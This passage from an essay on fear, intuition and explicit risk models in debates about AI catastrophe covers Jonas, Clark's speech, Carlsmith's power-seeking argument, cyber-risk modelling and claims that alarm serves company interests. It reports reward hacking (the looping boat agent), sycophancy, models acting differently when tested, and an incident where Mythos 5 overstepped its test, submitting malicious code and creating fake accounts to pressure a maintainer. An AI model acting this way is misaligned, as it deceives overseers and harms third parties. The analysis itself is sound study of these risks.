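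Hayenhjelm thinks democratic principles already settle whether the public should take part in decisions about risk. If the aim were only moral insight, one very perceptive adviser might be enough. Roeser agrees that this is possible in theory, but says that in practice nobody sees every side of a complicated decision, and experts tend to look mainly at what they can measure. Another commentator, Steffen Steinert, asked how people could improve their emotional judgement, and Roeser recommended making it part of moral education throughout the curriculum.

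Sven Nyholm's commentary, *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?* (2020), criticises Roeser's belief in moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. He considers it controversial and unnecessary. Roeser concedes that people can accept the rest of her theory without it, but she thinks a good argument also needs the right starting point. A racist may reason consistently from the belief that some people are worth less than others, and compassion might reach him where argument can't. But racists have strong feelings too, and these often support their racism.

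### Disgust, fear and prejudice

The bioethicist Leon Kass faced this problem with another emotion. In 1997, soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, he published *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an essay against human cloning. Kass admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. He observed that few people can give a complete argument for why incest between consenting adults or eating human flesh is wrong, and that most would distrust anyone who needed one.

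The standard objection is that disgust has also supported prejudice. Many white Americans were once disgusted by marriage between black and white people, and would have said their disgust expressed a deep truth. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has documented similar disgust at Jews, women, gay people and members of low castes. Kass could reply that some kinds of repugnance survive reflection and others don't. That seems true, but then reflection separates the wise repugnance from the bigoted kind, and a person who reports only disgust hasn't yet made that distinction. Roeser gives disgust a smaller role. In her magazine essay, she says it can point to the ambiguous moral status of clones and human-animal hybrids, which leaves people with a question to discuss.

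Fear has an equally bad record. In 1942 the US government began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, into camps because officials and much of the public feared spying and sabotage. A federal commission later found no documented case of either by Japanese Americans on the West Coast, and in 1983 it blamed the detentions on race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership.

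But the commission could investigate the fear, even four decades later, because people who are afraid of something usually expect it to do some particular harm. Investigators can look for saboteurs, while nobody can look in the same way for whatever supposedly made interracial marriage disgusting. The objection from prejudice is therefore weaker against fear than against disgust, provided that someone checks for the feared harm before the government acts.

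Some fears of AI are easy to check. If people are afraid that a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves, researchers can examine its conversations. A fear of extinction is harder to check because nobody can wait to see whether it comes true, so investigators can examine only the steps that would lead to it. Some unease about AI is also closer to Kass's repugnance than to fear. A widow may recoil from a program that imitates her dead husband without expecting it to injure anyone. She may be right that something is wrong, but other people need reasons beyond her reaction before they make a law about it.

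### Jonas and the duty to imagine the worst

Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, thought that people fear too little. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that modern technology had made older ethics inadequate, because people can now do harm that lasts for centuries. He proposed a new rule that people should act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life" (quoted in Bertrand, 2019, *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*).

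Jonas saw a psychological problem with this rule. We readily fear dangers to ourselves or our children, but we feel almost nothing on behalf of strangers who will live in 300 years. He therefore thought we have a duty to imagine the harm we might do them, vividly enough to be afraid. He called this method the "heuristics of fear". Ferguson points out that "heuristic" comes from the Greek for "discover", and that Jonas seems to have meant discovery rather than the word's usual sense of a mental shortcut. Jonas wrote that moral philosophy must "consult our fears prior to our wishes". In *The Heuristics of Fear*, Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) summarises the idea as recognising what matters to us when we see that it is at stake.

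For example, someone might imagine a future in which AI systems do all the work, make all the decisions and keep everyone healthy. If this frightens her, she may learn that she values having some control over her life, which she had never needed to think about, but she hasn't learned whether that future is likely. Jonas wrote that what people fear most isn't necessarily what most deserves fear, and he described the heuristics of fear as a useful first word but not the last.

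Jonas also advised that when some experts predict a catastrophe and others don't, we should listen to those who predict it. His reason was that humanity can recover from wasted caution but not from its own extinction, not that pessimists are better forecasters. The advice resembles maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs some evidence-based test of which forecasts are credible, because otherwise anyone could win an argument by predicting something worse. Jonas defended alarmists whose predictions fail, too. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, in a line quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. This defence is fair when people heeded the warning, but someone who was simply wrong can also use it.

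Ferguson also objects that reasoned argument might persuade people to care about future generations without frightening them. Jonas doesn't say who ought to be afraid or how much, and it would be odd to demand the same dread from a child as from a minister. Fear can also lead to despair or denial. The most serious objection is that Jonas thought a well-informed tyranny might handle an ecological crisis better than a democracy, and that people might have to accept a temporary loss of freedom to survive. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, defends him by arguing that the talk of tyranny was meant to frighten readers into changing their ways while they still had a choice. That may be what Jonas intended, but a reader who took him literally would learn to accept a dictator out of fear, which is what critics of fear in politics worry about.

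### When a trained hunch deserves trust

Jonas asked people to frighten themselves by imagining things. Other fears come from long experience, and these have a better claim to be evidence about facts. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed a fire commander who had ordered his crew out of a burning house without knowing why. Moments later, the floor they had been standing on collapsed because the main fire was in the basement. Looking back, the commander realised that the room had been too hot and the fire too quiet.

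In 2009 Klein published a joint paper with Daniel Kahneman, who was best known for showing how intuition goes wrong. They agreed that an expert's hunch deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally don't. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of a hunch when neither condition holds.

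AI researchers are uneasy about several different things, and the conditions apply differently to each:

| What a researcher is uneasy about | Are there reliable cues? | When does the researcher find out? |
|---|---|---|
| This training run will teach the system to cheat on its task | Probably, from many similar runs | Within hours or weeks |
| The next generation of systems will be far more capable | Some, from a trend across a few generations | After months or years |
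| An AI system will escape human control and cause a catastrophe | Unknown, since there are no past cases | Never, or too late |

A researcher who has watched hundreds of training runs may well sense that one is going wrong before she can say how, and her colleagues would be wise to investigate. Her sense that the next generation of systems will be much better also deserves some weight. Her dread of a catastrophe meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, which are an environment with regular patterns and enough opportunity to learn them. Skill at judging training runs doesn't guarantee skill at predicting catastrophes, and Kahneman and Klein noted that experts often fail to notice where their skill ends. So if senior staff at Anthropic are more worried than junior staff, as Samuel Marks reported, their extra experience should carry most weight when the worry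 concerns how the systems behave in training and testing.

The same goes for researchers who feel no unease. Yann LeCun has had no more feedback about AI catastrophes than Geoffrey Hinton has, so his calm is no better as evidence than Hinton's gut feeling. Anyone who wants to know which of them is right has to look at their arguments.

Kahneman and Klein also described how feedback can mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. An AI company could similarly cause the harm it feared if it rushed to build a dangerous system because it worried that a careless rival would build one first.

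### Jack Clark and the child in the dark

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic, gave the best-known defence of fear from inside an AI company. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a conference speech he gave in Berkeley and published in October 2025, Clark (2025) recalls seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child. When he turned on the light, they were clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, people turn on the light and find real creatures. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded by accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering.

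Clark supports his fear with several observations. For more than a decade he has watched AI systems gain new abilities as developers gave them more computing power, and he sees no technical barrier ahead. He also recalls a boat-racing game that he and Dario Amodei wrote about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. An AI agent trained to play the game was rewarded for its score. It kept hitting the same high-scoring barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark thinks chatbots have the same fault. If a friend in a manic episode said he was selling everything he owned, Clark would tell him to sleep on it, whereas a chatbot might tell him he was absolutely right.

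His newest evidence was Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. In Anthropic's tests it showed many more signs of situational awareness, meaning that it sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI system. Clark says his argument does not depend on whether such systems are conscious. They frighten him because nobody can fully explain or predict them. Situational awareness is a practical worry too, because a system that can tell when people are testing it might behave better in the test than elsewhere. AI systems had also begun to write substantial parts of the code used to build their successors. Clark expects that such systems will eventually have views about how they would like to be designed.

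These observations support an argument that doesn't mention fear:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable quickly, and there is no obvious reason for this to stop soon.
2. They sometimes pursue a goal that differs from the one their developers intended, and developers can't reliably prevent it.
3. They increasingly act as though they know what they are, which may make tests of their behaviour less reliable.
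4. They are doing more of the work of building the next systems.
5. So serious accidents are possible, and people outside the companies can't tell how likely they are.
6. So the law should make companies publish what they know.

A critic can dispute any of these steps. For instance, the boat did no real damage, and a more capable system with a similar fault wouldn't necessarily do a great deal. But the argument doesn't depend on the fear, because its conclusion is modest. Even people who think a disaster unlikely might want companies to publish their test results. To justify a halt to AI development, Clark would have needed to say how a catastrophe might happen and roughly how likely it is, and he doesn't. He says he can't rule out that an AI system will one day want to shape its successor, but that would be true whether the chance were one in three or one in a million.

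His fear does add testimony. He has watched the technology closely for years, so his expectation of further progress deserves some weight, but he has had no more feedback about catastrophes than anyone else. His fear also adds some claims that the observations don't support. He calls AI "a real and mysterious creature" and warns that anyone who believes it isn't real is guaranteed to lose. A sceptic could accept everything he reports about Sonnet 4.5 and the boat and still think that AI is a tool, if an unreliable one. His warning is a fear-based argument, because it makes disbelief frightening without showing that it is false.

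Clark is more persuasive when he turns to other people's fears. He wants AI companies to spend less time explaining their own worries and more time asking the public about theirs. He says people who are anxious about jobs should force the companies to share economic data, and people who are anxious about children's safety should make them monitor for harm and publish what they find. This treats fear as a clue about what to investigate, and the findings might show whether parents, for example, were right to worry.

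Data wouldn't help with every fear Clark describes. One of his wife's relatives, a schoolteacher, had a nightmare about being stuck in traffic behind a car that wouldn't move. She honked and screamed, but she knew it was a robot car and there was nothing she could do. The dream seems to be about having nobody to complain to, so statistics on how rarely such cars break down wouldn't address it. Clark says the rest of the world deserves a vote on AI, which would come closer to addressing that fear.

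## The view that the case for concern rests on explicit models

Jack Clark didn't say how an AI catastrophe might happen or how likely it is, but others have tried to say both. They set out the case for concern in numbered premises, sometimes with a probability for each. They think it's irrelevant to accuse them of being afraid, because any fear they have follows from the argument and isn't one of its premises.

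The dangers that people who hold this view describe would be a reason to act whether or not anyone was afraid, like the cracked valve at the chemical plant. They also don't have to claim to be calm, because other people can check their written argument for mistakes caused by fear.

### Four premises and how to dispute them

A short version of the argument has four premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems that make plans and carry them out in pursuit of goals.
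2. Some of these goals will differ from the ones people wanted the systems to have.
3. A system with such a goal will often have an incentive to gain resources and avoid correction, because both would help it to reach the goal.
4. Competition will push companies to deploy such systems before they know how to make them safe.

If all four premises are true, AI systems may gain a great deal of power that nobody meant to give them, and people may be unable to take it back. None of them is about anyone's feelings, and a critic can reject each on its merits.

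Companies already use AI systems for long tasks without human supervision. A critic of the first premise might object that companies will do most of their work with collections of narrow tools, none of which plans anything, but this objection is weaker than it was a few years ago.

The second premise comes from how developers train these systems. They reward behaviour they can measure but don't directly choose the goals a system ends up with, which is how Clark's boat came to drive in circles. A critic can answer that developers will notice bad behaviour during training and penalise it until it stops. That might not work if a system could learn to behave well only when people are watching.

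The third premise relies on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals might all seek the same resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this idea and that none of its leading defences establishes one. Showing that power would be useful to a system doesn't show that the system would try to get it, just as a violinist could use a million dollars but very few violinists rob banks. Someone who accepts the strong version will reply that violinists also care about other people and expect to be caught, while a very capable system with the wrong goal might do neither. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sensibly lists bad goals and power-seeking as separate claims, since evidence for the first isn't automatically evidence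 for the second.

A critic of the fourth premise can point out that companies also have strong reasons to hold back. A disaster would bring lawsuits, new regulation and angry customers, and smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings. Defenders of the premise worry that the least careful company may deploy a risky system anyway and pressure the others to keep up.

### Carlsmith's six premises

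The best-known long version is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on catastrophic risks. Carlsmith uses some frightening language, describing building agents much more intelligent than humans as "playing with fire", but he also examines a comparison that other people use. Some argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so we should be careful about building something more intelligent than ourselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from airtight, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

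His argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He asks whether, by 2070, they will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

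| Premise | Carlsmith's figure in 2021 | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Progress in AI may be slower |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Narrower tools may do the work |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training may remove most of the tendency, and tests may reveal the rest |
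| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act in time |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may regain control after the first disasters |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The systems might still create a good future |

Each figure assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The 40% for premise 5, for example, is the chance that humanity loses power permanently in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Because the figures are conditional in this way, Carlsmith can multiply them:

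0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about.

The first five premises are about what will happen, but the sixth is partly a value judgement, because people have to decide what would make a future good. Emotions might help them decide in the way that Sabine Roeser describes.

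Open Philanthropy invited other people to review the report, and twelve reviewers gave figures that it could publish. They differed a lot over premises 3 and 5, so it is worth changing those two and leaving the rest alone. Ben Garfinkel gave premise 3 only 15%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner gave premise 5 only 20%. With those figures the result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.95 ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

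Eli Lifland gave the same two premises 75% and 80%, which gives a result of about 19%. Replacing Carlsmith's figures for these two premises with a reviewer's can therefore divide his estimate by five or nearly quadruple it. When Carlsmith used his own low and high figures for all the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%.

The reviewers' own totals varied even more. Half of them put the risk at 2% or less, and four put it above 10%. The lowest figure, 0.00002% or 1 in 5 million, came from David Thorstad. The highest, above 77%, came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He calls 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

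The form of the argument can also bias the answer. People are often reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower total. Five premises at 80% each give 33%, and ten give 11%. People may also set the later probabilities too low because they don't properly imagine that the earlier premises have come true. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, so the total is a lower bound. Carlsmith discusses all three problems. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that the check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

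### Newer models, mostly of cyberattacks

Carlsmith was estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Some researchers have since started from harms that are already common and asked how much AI adds to them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
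2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each of these for a world in which attackers don't use AI.
4. Choose some indicators of what AI systems can do, such as their scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each estimate.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total damage.

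Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 gangs each attempt 10 attacks a year, that 2% of the attempts succeed and that each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. Suppose AI then helps 20 more gangs get started, raises the number of attempts to 15 per gang and raises the success rate to 3%. The damage per successful attack hasn't changed, but the expected yearly total is now $27 million. The higher success rate alone would have raised it to only $15 million, so a model that included only that change would miss much of the increase.

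The experts give a best guess and a range for each estimate. A computer then picks values at random from those ranges, works out the total and repeats this many times, so that the result reflects how unsure the experts are. Murray and colleagues think building the scenarios helps even before anybody adds numbers, because a scenario may show that a single AI ability opens up a whole route to harm. Regulators can then use the numbers to set limits. In American aviation, for instance, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The main weakness is that there are few data on harm that AI has caused, so the estimates are hard to check against events.

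*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateurs' phishing emails to spying by the most capable states. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed them, and then estimated again. For the other eight, the researchers used language models playing the part of experts. The AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing.

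The researchers rightly advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two groups, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. AI systems have also improved a great deal since the estimates were made. The method can partly allow for this, because anyone can enter a newer test score. The researchers had already estimated considerably higher damage once AI could reliably do every task in their two hacking tests.

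Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that such test scores are only one input to an estimate of risk, though companies often publish them as if they measured risk itself. The harm also depends on who uses the system, against whom and how. They found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can't easily give such guarantees, because they don't design the inner workings of their systems part by part, the way engineers design a reactor.

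People who work on these models say openly that they still have much to do. The European Union's code of practice for AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what that is. Nuclear engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed. It is also unclear how to tell a good risk model from a bad one, and who should build and check these models. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a non-profit group, co-wrote all four of these papers, so they are better seen as one research programme than as four independent endorsements.

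None of this work confirms Carlsmith's 5% estimate. The cyber models start from crimes that already happen, and there is no such baseline for AI systems permanently taking power from humanity. Murray and his co-authors hope the method will also work for loss of control, but they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks.

### An unplanned attack as evidence

Some indirect evidence about loss of control shows how an observation can enter a model like Carlsmith's. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the system went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case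 it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm.

AISI's researchers then repeated the test in simulated settings. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the system often reasoned, on bad grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

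The Mythos 5 case bears mainly on Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways. Mythos 5 had a narrow task, and it used deception to try to get access that nobody had authorised. But it was trying to complete that task, and the reports don't describe an attempt to keep itself running or to resist correction. So the case is only a partial example of the power-seeking Carlsmith describes.

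AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests systems under permissive conditions, giving them internet access and turning off some safety filters, so nobody should expect the same rate in ordinary use. Some of the evidence is also reassuring. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the worst run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. If some capable systems rarely do this, developers may be able to prevent it.

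To update the model, a reader has to judge how much more likely such an incident would be if premise 3 were true than if it were false, and people will disagree about this ratio. If the incident is twice as likely, the odds of premise 3 double. Carlsmith's 40% is odds of 2 to 3, which become 4 to 3, or 57%, and his total rises from about 5% to about 7%. If the incident is only 1.2 times as likely, the probability of premise 3 rises to 44% and the total to just under 6%.

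### "Feelings dressed up as numbers"

The main objection to this view is that the numbers are still guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say they think such numbers are worse than useless to governments, because writing a guess as a percentage gives it more authority. They say that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

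An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Extinction from AI has no such class. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Explicit models can rely on a well-tested theory, as they do for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur, and they can use physics to help work out how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. But the risk from AI depends on technological progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

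That leaves personal judgement, which other people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show skill at this kind of forecast. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, so he rates a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. This large error barely hurts his scores, because rare disasters come up so seldom. Telling the two apart with confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

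They also suspect that the guesses are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and among safety researchers a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, estimates from different groups of experts varied by a factor of 100 or more. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that a guess can't provide one.

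This criticism is largely right about the overall probability estimates, and Carlsmith supplies some of the evidence for it. He writes that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, and that the people he talks to most about AI mostly worry about it already. So fear can affect the estimates even in an argument that never mentions it. Quoting "5%" as though it had been measured is the mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

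It does much less damage to the premises. A critic can ask, as Thorstad does, whether power-seeking is likely without assigning it a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor do something similar in a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they argue that companies won't give a system important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that pursued its goals in a foolishly literal way would fail early. This is a good objection to Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, though it is weaker against a system that behaves well until it has more power.

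Carlsmith makes a modest case for using numbers. He thinks that a phrase such as "significant risk" hides disagreement, and that people who try to influence the future are betting on it whether or not they state the odds. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to show that people interpret the same number very differently. It also supports Carlsmith, because if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have known that she saw a 15% chance of catastrophe.

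A model can also partly answer the complaint about reference classes, because it divides an unprecedented event into steps, some of which have precedents. For example, many times in the past, companies have released faulty products under competitive pressure and governments have tightened the rules after an accident. Permanent disempowerment has no precedent, so any overall estimate that includes that step is still a guess, but readers can see which part was guessed.

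Another reply is that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development because they consider such restrictions unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader who commented on the essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also be adequate if it were high.

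Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the essay that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates, while people who oppose the restrictions don't. That is a reasonable principle about who must justify a law, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, and "nobody knows" supports an estimate of 0.01% no better than one of 10%. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk also needs a justification. Narayanan and Kapoor could give one by explaining, step by step, how restrictions would do harm. That explanation would itself be an explicit risk model, which readers could judge without a percentage.

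### What rough numbers are good for

Even if every number in a model comes from intuition, other people can find mistakes in it. In the ransomware study, one expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had ignored the starting figure. Two of the nine scenarios also had the odd result that AI reduced the expected damage. Murray and colleagues traced this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers, and partly to their failure to reproduce the original ranges of uncertainty. That view might be correct, but the failure to reproduce the ranges is a technical fault. Nobody could have found these problems if the experts had said only that they were "fairly worried about ransomware".

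Explicit models also let people trace a disagreement to particular premises. Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. Most of that gap comes from two premises, though it may look like a difference in temperament. Thorstad gave 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5, while Carlsmith gave 40% to each. If Thorstad used Carlsmith's figures for those two and kept his own for the other four, his total would rise from about 1 in 5 million to about 1 in 140. In his review, Thorstad asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, which is also the subject of his 2026 paper.

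New evidence can then change particular inputs. In 2021 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would build APS systems by 2070 or have much reason to. Companies now compete to build AI agents, and Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 because it can find and exploit security flaws, so the first two premises look much more likely. Even if we raise both to 100%, though, Carlsmith's total is still just under 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% therefore can't rely on rapid progress alone, and has to argue that the systems will be hard to control or that people will respond badly.

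The same change matters more for some of the sceptics. The philosopher David Wallace put the total risk at 2%, mainly because he gave the first premise only a 10% probability. If he came to think that APS systems were certain to arrive by 2070 and kept his other figures, his total would be about 17%. He might not keep them, because he suspected that people would have to understand the goals of AI systems to build such powerful ones. He would also have to ask whether developers have gained that understanding.

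A model with separate steps is also more useful to a legislator than a single p(doom) estimate, because a law can affect only some of the steps. If mandatory testing lowered the probability of Carlsmith's fourth premise from 65% to 40%, by catching more dangerous systems before companies deploy them, his total would fall from about 5% to about 3%. These figures are not very reliable, but a legislator who doubts that testing would catch a system that behaves well only in tests can ask the law's proponents why they expect the premise's probability to fall.

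## The view that the alarm serves interests, and whether motive counts against a warning

Few people who hear that AI might kill everyone will check Carlsmith's premises. They hear that well-informed people are worried, and have to decide whether to believe them. Some critics advise them to ask who gains from the alarm. One answer is that AI companies do, because fear advertises their products and could lead to rules that hold back smaller rivals. Another is that powerful companies gain because talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing.

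### How companies could gain from fear

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of the commercial argument. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) borrows economists' story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, got rich because the ban shut down their legal competitors. Andreessen casts people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe as the Baptists. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone can use and modify.

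Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Suppose that an AI safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the rule, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to close. The large company might support the rule even if the rule did nothing for safety. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, and Andreessen says the Baptists give the bootleggers cover even when the Baptists are right. So his argument is mainly about how to write the rules. A legislator could accept all of it,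 still believe the warnings, and exempt small companies from the rule.

Fear may also work as advertising. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that customers who are told AI could wipe out civilisation will assume it can deal with their email. Serazio thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, and that the risks may still be real.

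The political scientist Ian Bremmer made a similar case for GZERO Media in September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were moving towards selling shares to the public for the first time, and were spending huge sums, much of it borrowed, on data centres. He argued that excitement about their products would help them sell shares, but that a slowdown would also suit them because they were struggling to finance and build the data centres. Bremmer thinks AI's leaders exaggerate, some subconsciously and some strategically, but he takes the underlying risks seriously enough to want an international regulator.

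The timing of the warnings looks convenient. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for IPOs within a fortnight in June. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, said the talk of a slowdown seemed to him like "pre-IPO marketing". But he thought the companies were trying to calm a public backlash against AI, which is nearly the opposite of frightening people into buying it.

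Anthropic proposed to suspend development only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, a condition that few people expect to be met soon. A company might propose this because it wanted credit for caution without having to slow down, or because it was frightened and thought that a careless rival would overtake it. The proposal is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

### Does the alarm pay?

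For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked financial analysts about warnings of AI's dangers. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that the danger, if anything, helps AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. The investor Paul Kedrosky said that some of his peers expect the talk of doom to backfire by prompting the White House to take a share of an AI company. Naveen Sarma of S&P said that the end of civilisation doesn't really come up in meetings with investors. If his experience is typical, the warnings aren't doing much to sell shares, but they don't seem to be putting buyers off either.

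Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the warnings "a massive failure" if companies meant them as marketing. Politicians responded with calls for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations. The National Memo's *No Brakes! Anthropic Speeding Toward IPO As The World Awaits AI Disaster* suggests that Anthropic is hurrying to sell shares because a serious accident, such as a plane crash caused by AI, would make them almost worthless. If so, the hurry would be a sign that the company's leaders are sincerely worried.

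Companies with dangerous products usually play the dangers down. Swoboda and colleagues give the tobacco and energy industries as examples. They also cite a 2024 whistleblower complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If fear were good for business, a company would have little reason to do this. They found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry.

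The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because a more dangerous AI system is often more capable, while being deadlier doesn't make a cigarette more appealing to buyers. Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the news site TechCrunch, said that investors may read danger as a sign of technical leadership, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that the latest incidents, in which companies lost control of their own AI agents, seemed to show that the companies hadn't fully mastered their systems and didn't look like carefully packaged publicity.

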